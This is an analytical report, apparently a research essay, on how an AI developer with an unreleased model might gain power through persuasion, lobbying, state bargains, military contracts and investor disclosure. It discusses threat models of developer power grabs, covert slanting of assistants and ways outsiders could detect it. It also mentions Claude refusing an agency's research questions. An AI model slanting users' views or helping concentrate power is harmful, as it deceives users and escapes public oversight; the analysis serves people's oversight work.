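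In the 2020 presidential election, Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by a combined 43,000 votes. Those states have about 18 million adults. If all of them saw the advertisement, about 8,000 votes would change under the original assumptions. The margin would shift by up to 16,000 if each of those voters switched sides. That could decide a very close race, like Florida's in 2000, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes, but it would not overturn Biden's combined margin in those three states.

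Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, against $100 for ordinary advertising. But they assumed that advertisements keep only 1% of their effect in real life and that chatbots keep all of it. If advertisements kept 14%, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

### Officials and the work of lobbying

Reaching people is less of an obstacle when the target is a committee chair or a regulator, because there are few of them and large developers can already get meetings. It also matters less if the persuasive effect fades, since an official might sign something the next day.

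No comparable experiment has tested AI on officials, but evidence from other people suggests that its advantage over human persuaders would be smaller with them. Among participants who already knew a lot about an issue, the AI beat human persuaders by 5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. Officials usually have expert staff and hear from the other side. They would also probably meet a human lobbyist rather than a chatbot. The coached debaters show how hard it is for a person to copy the AI's advantage, though a lobbyist can also give officials a long memo.

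An unreleased model would probably help a developer more with preparing for meetings with officials than with the meetings themselves. Agents could check how each clause of a long bill affects existing law, draft amendments, and write a briefing for each of the 535 members of Congress on the bill's effects in their district or state. Public models can already do much of this, but a stronger one could complete longer tasks with fewer mistakes.

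A large developer could afford to have lawyers write these briefings instead. If each took 40 hours at $1,000 an hour, all 535 would cost about $21 million. The model's main advantage would therefore be speed, for example when legislators rewrite a bill overnight. Members of Congress and their staff would still have to find time to read the briefings.

Lobbying can also include faking public support. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million public comments on a 2017 US proposal about internet regulation were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them without advanced AI. If a model wrote every comment differently, investigators could no longer identify fakes by their repeated wording, but they could still ask the people named as senders whether they had sent them.

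### What money already buys

AI developers and their executives already spend openly on political influence. According to federal filings, OpenAI spent about $1.8 million on lobbying in 2024 and Anthropic about $0.7 million, and both have increased their spending since.

Much more money goes to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks focused on AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules and has Anthropic's backing. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports these results:

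| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so the win rates don't show how much the spending affected the results. According to The Intercept's analysis, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

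The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, who also lost (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

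Larger sums also failed. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, but Democrats won nearly all the statewide races, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do more harm than good. A developer would find it hard to change that view with better-written messages, particularly if voters knew who had sent them.

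Campaigns can already get most of what a secret model would add to mass persuasion by spending more money. In the example above, each conversation cost about $3.70, so all 1.15 million would cost about $4.2 million. If the model were twice as persuasive, the campaign would win another 57,000 votes. It could win about as many by spending another $4.2 million to reach the other half of American adults with the weaker model. That is about half of what Leading the Future spent against Bores. A better model would be worth more once a campaign had reached everyone willing to talk.

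### A company's own assistant

A developer with a popular assistant can reach a large audience without paying for its attention. More than a billion people bring questions to ChatGPT each week. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei named AI companies as a risk, partly because some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. He warned that a company could use its products to "brainwash" its users.

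Suppose 50 million voters use one assistant and a tenth of them ask it about an election issue. If slightly slanted answers changed the votes of 1% of those who asked, that would be 50,000 votes, nearly as many as in the advertising example. The 1% is a guess, but it is much smaller than the effects in the experiments. An assistant may also have more influence than a stranger. *Artificial Influence* (2023) suggests that a system could persuade its user more effectively if it had a personal relationship with them.

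This power comes mostly from owning the assistant. An unreleased model could help by testing which answers change people's minds, or by training the public model to give them, but a developer could bias its assistant without any lead. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly write in their paper on debaters that even if both sides of an argument can buy the same AI, its supplier can decide which positions the AI will argue for.

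On the day of the 2010 US midterm elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Robert Bond and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2012 that this led to about 340,000 extra votes. Facebook showed the message to users of all parties, but a company could remind only those likely to support its preferred candidate.

A developer could also steer customers towards its own products. The European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 for placing its own shopping service above competitors' in search results. An assistant that recommends a single product would give its owner more influence than a list of links does, and users wouldn't see the alternatives.

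### Who could notice

A developer could hide a model's role most easily in lobbying. Officials would know which company had sent a briefing, but a good briefing from an unreleased model looks much like one from an expensive law firm. A lobbyist who prepared with the model would likewise look much like one who prepared with the law firm. The developer's staff would know the model had been used, as would any outside firm that worked with its drafts.

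Mass persuasion is harder to hide because some of the voters it reaches will pass the messages to journalists or opponents. The sponsor may be less obvious. Companies that sell AI texting told Javaid that their clients are reluctant to go public, and Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm that can run advertisements on issues without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are texting with a bot, but that doesn't show how capable the bot is. Outsiders would also struggle to infer the use of a secret model from an election result, since many other things affect votes.

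Everyone knows which company is responsible for an assistant, so a developer that used one to persuade people would have to hide that it was influencing them. Crude attempts fail quickly. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

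A slight tilt would be much harder to notice, because each user sees only their own conversations. Researchers could detect one by asking the same questions many times and comparing the answers with earlier ones. If the share of answers favouring one side rose from 50% to 60%, about 400 answers from before the change and 400 from after would usually be enough to show it. A rise to 52% would take nearly 10,000 from each period. They would need answers saved from before the change, and accounts like those of ordinary users in case the assistant treated some people differently.

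## Bargains with governments and armed forces

A developer that wants military power will probably have to bargain with a government, even if it has won over voters or officials. Building its own force would take weapons, people who can use and repair them, legal permission to own them, and time, whereas governments already have armed forces.

### Why a company can't raise an army

Davidson and colleagues write that building a significant military force currently takes many people a long time, which makes it visible. Recruits and suppliers would talk about it, and every US state restricts private armies.

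Even Wagner, the best-known private army of recent years, depended on a state. Vladimir Putin said Russia had paid it about 86 billion roubles (roughly $1 billion) in the year to May 2023. When Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, marched on Moscow that June, he gave up within about a day. He died in a plane crash two months later.

A small force can seize a country if the rest of the army stands aside. Davidson and colleagues mention 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten soldiers who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. But those men already belonged to the army, and soldiers would have much less reason to stand aside for a company.

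A developer can hack without soldiers, but hacking can't hold territory or stop the police from arresting an executive. Someone who could hack far better than anyone else might take over an army's robots, but Davidson and colleagues accept that armies don't yet have enough autonomous weapons for this to work.

Davidson and colleagues also describe a company that openly builds factories and general-purpose robots, then switches them to making weapons when the government tries to break it up. Britain's industrial lead similarly helped it to conquer other countries, though thousands of firms shared that lead. Davidson and colleagues think building weapons in secret from the start would be riskier and less plausible. Either plan would need robots that can do nearly all physical work, and no such robots exist.

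### Could a lead of months be decisive?

A developer has no army of its own, so it could offer to make a government's army much stronger. A decisive military advantage is the ability to defeat any rival, or force it to give in, with acceptable losses and before it can catch up.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The US had only about 50 bombs at the time, and it responded by flying in food and coal. Its four-year lead in nuclear weapons didn't let it dictate terms, partly because the bombs took so long to make.

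Production would delay AI-designed weapons too. Suppose a model designs a better interceptor drone in one month, and testing it and refitting a factory take 15 more. The first drones arrive in month 16, ten months after a six-month lead has ended. A rival that designs the same drone six months later still doesn't get it until month 22, so if the leader's factory makes 2,000 a month, the leader has 12,000 drones before the rival has any. That could matter in a war already under way, but the rival could catch up sooner by copying captured drones or by starting with bigger factories.

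An AI developer could supply software for an army's existing weapons before losing its lead. A stronger model might guide drones better or find flaws in an enemy's networks. Such software is the most plausible way for a lead of a few months to matter militarily, although officers would still have to test and trust it.

Nuclear deterrence is a harder obstacle. If an attacker destroys each of a rival's $n$ warheads with probability $p$, and each attempt is independent, the chance that none survive is $p^n$. Against 300 warheads, slightly more than France has, an attacker that destroys each one with 99% probability has a 5% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9%, the chance is 74%. For a 90% chance, the attacker's failure rate could be no higher than about 1 in 2,850 per warhead. It also couldn't rehearse the attack.

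Attempts to disable individual weapons might not be independent, since an attacker could try to disable many at once by hacking the systems that command them. Nuclear states prepare for losing those systems. For example, each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister with orders to follow if the government has been destroyed.

Rivals would also react before the advantage was complete. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed about to make that rival dominant. Secrecy might delay the sabotage, but Davidson and colleagues expect major adversaries to have insiders in each other's leading AI projects. When President Truman hinted to Stalin in July 1945 that the US had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about it from his spies.

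Davidson and colleagues reply that a single AI project could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. If robots could also build what the AI designed, a lead of a few months might matter as much as a lead of years normally does. Until then, a lead of months is unlikely to be decisive against a nuclear-armed state. It could help a state defeat a much weaker country, but that state would probably win anyway.

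### What each side can offer

Developers and the US government have already traded most of the things that such a bargain would include.

| Who gives | What they give | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Early access | An invitation to show agencies some models up to 30 days before other partners (June 2026) |
| Developer | Military and intelligence work | Eight companies' agreements to run AI on the Pentagon's classified networks (May 2026) |
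| Developer | Denial to others | OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6's wide release at the government's request (June 2026) |
| State | Contracts | Up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (July 2025) |
| State | Energy and land | Faster federal permits for data centres (July 2025) |
| State | Lighter rules | An order that rules out compulsory licences for new models (June 2026) |
| State | Protection from rivals | Help with guarding data centres, vetting staff and stopping others from copying models (June 2026) |
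| State | A seat where decisions are made | A meeting of 24 technology companies with the energy secretary (December 2025) |

The December meeting was about the Genesis Mission, a programme to bring AI into government science. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) lists Nvidia, Google and OpenAI among the companies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11, a memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June, mentions the eight classified agreements.

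Energy and land may be the most valuable things the state can offer an AI developer. Sanger (2026) points out in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data centre than to release the model it helps create.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump also told agencies to close the gap between the AI that the public can buy and the AI that national security staff can use. Those staff apparently had less advanced AI than the public, so a developer with an unreleased model may be further ahead of the government than of the public.

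### Early access

A government that wants to test an unreleased model has to persuade the developer to share it, unless a law requires access. The UK's AI Security Institute can't compel a developer to hand over a model, so it needed Anthropic's cooperation to test Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic had the stronger bargaining position, but it also benefited from the test, because the institute's published results supported the company's claims about the model's hacking ability. Anthropic also said it was discussing that ability with US officials.

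Two months later, Trump signed an order on frontier models. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (Binary Breakaway, 2026) traces the order to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. Under the terms in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and may help officials choose those partners.

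The 30 days count back from a planned release, so a developer that never plans a release has no date to count from. A developer may ask whether a model in development is covered, but doesn't have to. A model that was excellent at trading or persuasion but not at hacking might fall outside the scheme. If a developer kept a covered model internal for six months and gave officials the full 30 days, officials would have the model for about a sixth of that time.

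Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, questioned whether the review arrangement was truly voluntary. The export controls on Mythos in June had already shown developers that officials could do more than make requests, so the government had more leverage than the order's wording suggests.

Partners also give something in return for early access. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) warns companies that officials may ask them for sensitive information and a continuing commitment to work with the government.

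### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted the right to put Anthropic's models to "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on keeping its limits on mass surveillance inside the United States and on autonomous weapons, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

On 3 March the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The designations let the government bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

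In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that she found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that designating it a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation". Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, stresses that Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. But the government couldn't punish Anthropic outside the disputed contract for refusing the government's terms and criticising it in public.

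On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation two to one. Lin's case concerned a law about risks from an "adversary", but the law in the Washington case covers risks from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes. The majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant harm. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought this law also required malice.

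The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, which is true of almost any AI supplier. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* concludes that the government may now be able to use a law associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions get in its way. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

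The Pentagon had leverage because it could buy elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own agreement in late February, within hours of Trump telling agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, but said the deal ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or to direct autonomous weapons. It also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety filters, which gave it more control than handing over a copy would. The Pentagon's need for a quick replacement may have helped OpenAI get those terms.

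Anthropic lost military business but kept its limits and its other customers, and it still listed its shares in November. If it had been the only company with a suitable model, the Pentagon could not have switched so easily, but officials would also have had more reason to force Anthropic to cooperate. A bigger lead might therefore have gained it better terms or made it lose control of the model.

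Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy in NSPM-11. Agencies must ensure that no company can switch off, weaken or secretly change an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, with exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that agencies will write such requirements into future contracts.

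Elon Musk's control of Starlink, his satellite internet service, is an example of the kind of power this policy is meant to remove. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. The Ukrainians depended on his company's service, even though it had no weapons in that battle.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after the Washington ruling, Anthropic's leader signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

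Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord in which each company voluntarily promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, and hire an outside auditor. An independent board committee will review the results. According to Sanger, the companies also agreed to let outside experts work inside their development process and raise the alarm, which goes further than the pledges President Biden obtained in 2023.

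The accord gives the government no formal way to enforce these promises. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the companies can choose their own auditors. The controls mainly concern accidents and weapons, so an executive who used an obedient model to enrich the company could comply with all of them.

The companies gained more from this exchange, since they avoided binding rules in return for promises that many of them had already made in some form. But the government gave up none of its powers, and the accord doesn't define when officials may step in. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation of several AI companies is expected to compel testimony and documents. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super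 Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Ferguson has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would keep competitors out.

Officials met the six companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first board committee meeting by 31 January 2027.

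### How a state can take control

To get anything valuable from a government, a developer has to show at least some officials what its model can do. Those officials can then decide that the developer shouldn't control the model, and US law gives them several ways to act on that decision.

| Legal means | What the government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Make companies accept government orders and fill them first | Courts have apparently not decided whether it could force a developer to retrain a model |
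| Export controls | Restrict foreign access to a model | Don't normally stop a company from using its own model at home |
| Invention Secrecy Act (1951) | Forbid an inventor to disclose a patent application | Covers only inventions in patent applications |
| Federal law on patent use | Use a patented invention without permission | The owner can sue for payment |
| Supply chain law | Bar a company from government contracts | Can't make the company supply anything |

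Officials reportedly threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February before they turned to the supply chain laws.

A president probably couldn't seize an AI developer without authorization from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman's takeover of steel mills during the Korean War because no law allowed it. Congress could pass such a law. It did something similar in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put nuclear materials under government ownership and made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it.

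A government could also gain control gradually. Under NSPM-11, agencies may help willing companies to vet their staff and secure their data centres, which would also give officials a close view of how those companies work. If a developer puts a copy of its model on a classified network, the government may be able to keep using that copy after the two sides fall out. But the copy would soon be out of date. If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, a new model a year later would handle tasks eight times as long, so the developer keeps some leverage as long as it can withhold its next model.

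Davidson and colleagues worry more about a government that succeeds. If officials merged the leading projects into one, that project could be years ahead of everyone else, and the head of state might demand personal access to its best model. A developer that made a deal to increase its own power could end up helping the head of state gain power instead.

### Telling officials without telling the public

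A developer can disclose its capability to officials and still hide it from almost everyone else. Trump's June order provides for classified tests and nondisclosure requirements on the models that developers share. Officials finished the testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had not released it by 10 September, according to its *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders knew that companies could show the government their models early, but couldn't read the terms.

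After the December meeting, the White House repeated its assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders can check this assessment only against the discoveries the companies have published.

Telling officials about an unreleased capability protects the public only if they are willing to act against the developer. They may prefer to keep the capability secret, because their agencies want to use it or because they don't want rival states to learn of it. If only one agency knows, Congress and the courts may know no more than the public.

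Secrets shared with a government can leak. If 100 officials each had a 1% chance of leaking during a six-month lead, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. But thousands of people kept Ultra secret for almost three decades, so officials may be much more reliable than that.

A public statement also gives other people something to enforce. The Cato Institute suggests that the FTC could punish a company for breaking the promises it made in the accord, because it made them publicly. Customers, investors and journalists can also compare the company's conduct with those promises, which they can't do with private assurances to an agency.

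## Telling investors and chip suppliers but not the public

An AI developer can also use an unreleased model to raise money and secure chips before the model has earned anything. In November 2026, Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion before fees from its stock market listing and a private share sale that closed at the same time, based on figures in Anthropic (2026). That was about seven times its revenue in the previous quarter.

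To get a good price, a developer has to convince investors that its model is strong without teaching competitors how to match it.

### Arrow's problem

The difficulty of selling secrets, which Kenneth Arrow described in 1962, is greatest when the secret itself is for sale. Suppose a researcher offers a developer a new training method for $50 million. If the researcher explains the method first, the developer can use it without paying. Otherwise, the developer has no reason to believe the method is worth that much.

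An investor is in an easier position because it is buying shares, not the secret. The developer can show investors a model solving a hard problem without revealing its weights or how it was trained. But they still have to judge the model by what the developer chooses to show them. An investor that also builds models gains something even from a short demonstration, because its researchers then know what is possible.

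The simplest way for a developer to show investors its lead is a demonstration, but the developer can rehearse it. Theranos, a blood-testing company, raised more than $700 million with the help of demonstrations that made its machines look far more capable than they were, and it cited trade secrecy when people asked how they worked. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. Investors can protect themselves by bringing their own tasks for the model to attempt.

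Confidentiality agreements let a developer reveal more, but venture capitalists often refuse to sign them because they meet with many competing companies. It is also hard to prove that someone used an idea they had promised to keep secret.

Outside testers can report how well a model performs without revealing how it works. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to a version of this in October 2025, requiring an independent expert panel to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence.

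Investors can also pay in stages. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in instalments as OpenAI brought each gigawatt of computing into use. The investor then needs to check only that the developer has reached each milestone, but the developer waits longer for its money, a drawback if its lead is short.

Reputation can replace most of this evidence. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, at $32 billion in April 2025, before it had a product.

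### What a demonstration is worth

Suppose investors think a developer will be worth $1 trillion if its next model can automate most AI research, and $200 billion if it can't. They put the chance of success at 25%. Counting the new money, they value the company at

$$0.25 \times 1000 + 0.75 \times 200 = 400 \text{ billion dollars}.$$

The developer then shows them an unreleased model in private, and they raise their estimate to 50%, which makes the company worth $600 billion to them. The founder owned 20% of the company before the funding round.

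| | Company's value | Money raised | Share sold | Founder's stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | $400 billion | $60 billion | 15% | 17% |
| Demonstration, same money | $600 billion | $60 billion | 10% | 18% |
| Demonstration, same share sold | $600 billion | $90 billion | 15% | 17% |

Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. The extra $30 billion in the last row is more than three times that amount.

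The demonstration has this effect only if investors think a developer on course to succeed is three times as likely to be able to give it as one that isn't. That ratio moves the odds of success from 1:3 to 1:1. If investors suspect the demonstration was rehearsed and put the ratio at only 1.5, their estimate rises to 33% and the valuation to about $467 billion. An outside tester could therefore be worth tens of billions of dollars to a developer whose model really is that good.

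Keeping the model secret from investors too would cost the developer this money. It might cost more, because investors who expect strong developers to show their models will put a lower value on a developer that shows none. A developer that wants to hide its lead from the public therefore has a good reason to tell its investors.

### Private previews on record

Bill Gates described one such preview in his essay *The Age of AI Has Begun* (2023). In mid-2022 he challenged OpenAI to train a model that could pass an advanced school biology exam. That September he watched OpenAI's unreleased model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, and an outside expert graded its written answers. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March. Gates had left Microsoft's board in 2020, and there is no evidence that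 his exam led to the deal. Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019 and was already building GPT-4 into its search engine.

Investors have also received predictions that were not meant for the public. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on an Anthropic pitch document predicting that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". So far, Epoch AI's data show that leaders have held first place only briefly, which doesn't support that forecast.

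The evidence is weaker for Q*, an OpenAI research project. Reuters reported in November 2023 that some researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a powerful discovery shortly before it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI's employees were then preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge's source denied that the board had received one. Altman later called the reports an "unfortunate leak", so some research of this kind probably existed, but there is no evidence that it affected the share price.

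Mythos is the most recent case. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* noted that it had still not released the model widely. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, which were among the first partners in Project Glasswing, had been able to test Mythos Preview on their own software since April. All of them either held claims on Anthropic's shares or bought shares in November. They had better evidence about the model than ordinary investors did, but its existence was public and Anthropic gave them access to find security flaws. There is no public record of a separate preview for investors.

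### What the law requires

A private developer can tell some investors about an unreleased model and say nothing to everyone else. But the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, also covers sales of private companies' shares, so the developer can't lie to investors about the model or mislead them with half-truths. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not break the rule's ban on misleading statements.

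Staying silent is legally riskier when a company is buying shares. A developer might, for example, buy back its employees' shares at last year's price, knowing that an unreleased model has doubled their value. In 2011 the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a private drug company, for allegedly buying employees' shares at low prices without telling them that private equity firms had valued the company much more highly.

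Companies with publicly traded shares must also follow Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000. If such a company gives important nonpublic information to investment professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, it must give the public the same information, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and usually within about a day if it wasn't. AT&T paid $6.25 million in 2022 to settle the SEC's claim that its staff had privately steered analysts' forecasts.

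The regulation doesn't apply when the recipient has expressly agreed to keep the information confidential, and it generally doesn't cover ordinary business talks with suppliers. But a chip maker that also owns shares in the developer might count as a shareholder who is likely to trade, so a careful developer would ask it to sign a confidentiality agreement. If the chip maker then traded on the information, that could be insider trading.

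### What changed when Anthropic listed

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. Companies must do so at least 15 days before they start pitching the shares to investors, according to International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, and trading began the next day.

Anthropic must now follow Regulation FD and file regular reports. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over an important false statement in the prospectus without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive them. But Anthropic has no general duty to announce each new internal model, and it can still brief a supplier under a confidentiality agreement.

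In its filings, Anthropic valued its staff's use of Claude at the prices it charges customers, and said that this had exceeded its monthly spending on personnel (excluding pay in shares) since April, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The value rose more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling about once a month. Anthropic told investors that using computing internally compounds its gains, "further strengthening our leadership position".

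These figures don't show how far Anthropic's best internal model is ahead of public ones. An unreleased model has no customer price, so someone has to choose one before its use can be included in the total. The Tribune's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft among seven firms committing USD 26 billion to Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's presentation to investors described a single pool of computing that it can move between research, customers and internal use. Investors who pay for more computing can't tell from this how much of it will serve customers.

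Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and says the company claims it will lose to rivals without it. The filing's risk section warns that AI that contributes to Anthropic's research could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. So anyone who reads the filing can learn that Anthropic is betting on its internal models, but would need evidence like METR's to judge how well that is working.

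Anthropic also raised this money without its founders losing their votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and is held by a company that the seven co-founders own. Unlike the founder's 20% stake in the earlier example, which shrank as investors bought in, a stake like Class F keeps its votes however many ordinary shares the company sells. A separate trust can elect a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

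### Suppliers that own shares and build rival models

Several of Anthropic's suppliers have money in the company, and some compete with it.

| Supplier | Financial claim on Anthropic | Its own AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Bought $10 billion of shares in November | Gemini |
| Nvidia | Bought $10 billion | Nemotron |
| Microsoft | Bought $1 billion | MAI models, plus a large stake in OpenAI |
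| AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC | Bought $5 billion between them | No frontier models |
| Amazon | Notes convertible into shares worth about $152.8 billion at the listing price | Nova |
| SpaceXAI | Not part of the November sale | Grok |

The November amounts come from Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic's anchor investors?*, which reports that TSMC's board also approved up to $500 million for OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the value of Amazon's notes in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that SpaceXAI will supply up to $120.5 billion of computing under contracts that run into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available.

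Developers book chips and data centres long before they train models on them, so suppliers can roughly estimate the size of the next models from the size and timing of orders. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic could give Microsoft, Amazon and Google sensitive technical and business information that others couldn't get. Microsoft also kept rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 under the companies' October 2025 agreement.

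A supplier with its own models could use this knowledge to plan them, or serve its own researchers first when chips are scarce. Owning part of the customer weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. Amazon's notes convert into 1.84 billion Anthropic shares, about 11% of the total, which Asianet Newsable's *Google, Nvidia, AMD And Others To Invest $26B In Anthropic Alongside IPO* puts at roughly 16.9 billion based on the October filing. If Amazon's own models took a dollar of profit from Anthropic, Amazon would lose about 11 cents on its stake, for a net gain of about 89 cents. But it would also risk losing a customer that has promised to spend at least $110 billion with it by 2036.

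The shares that the seven suppliers bought in November carry no votes, but the suppliers could still delay deliveries. Anthropic protects itself mainly by using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, though three of the four also build competing models.

Suppliers take a large risk on the developer too. Asianet Newsable puts Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations at about $895 billion, roughly 11 years of revenue at October's annual rate of $81 billion. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reports that some data-centre companies have to borrow to build what Anthropic has ordered. Their lenders therefore also need reasons to believe that Anthropic will keep growing.

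### How far the secret spreads, and whether prices reveal it

Information given to investors often leaks. After Anthropic disclosed some financial details at an investor event in October, Reuters reported that some investors had cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. The public prospectus then confirmed several earlier Reuters stories about its contents, according to Saini and Wang in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. Twenty-two banks worked on the offering, and each needed staff who knew the numbers.

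These leaks were about money. A developer can show bankers its revenue without showing them its best model, and only a few technical people at each supplier need to know what a chip order is for. Outsiders can easily misread the order. In September 2025 Broadcom announced $10 billion of orders from an unnamed customer, and many analysts guessed it was OpenAI. Three months later Broadcom's chief executive said the customer was Anthropic.

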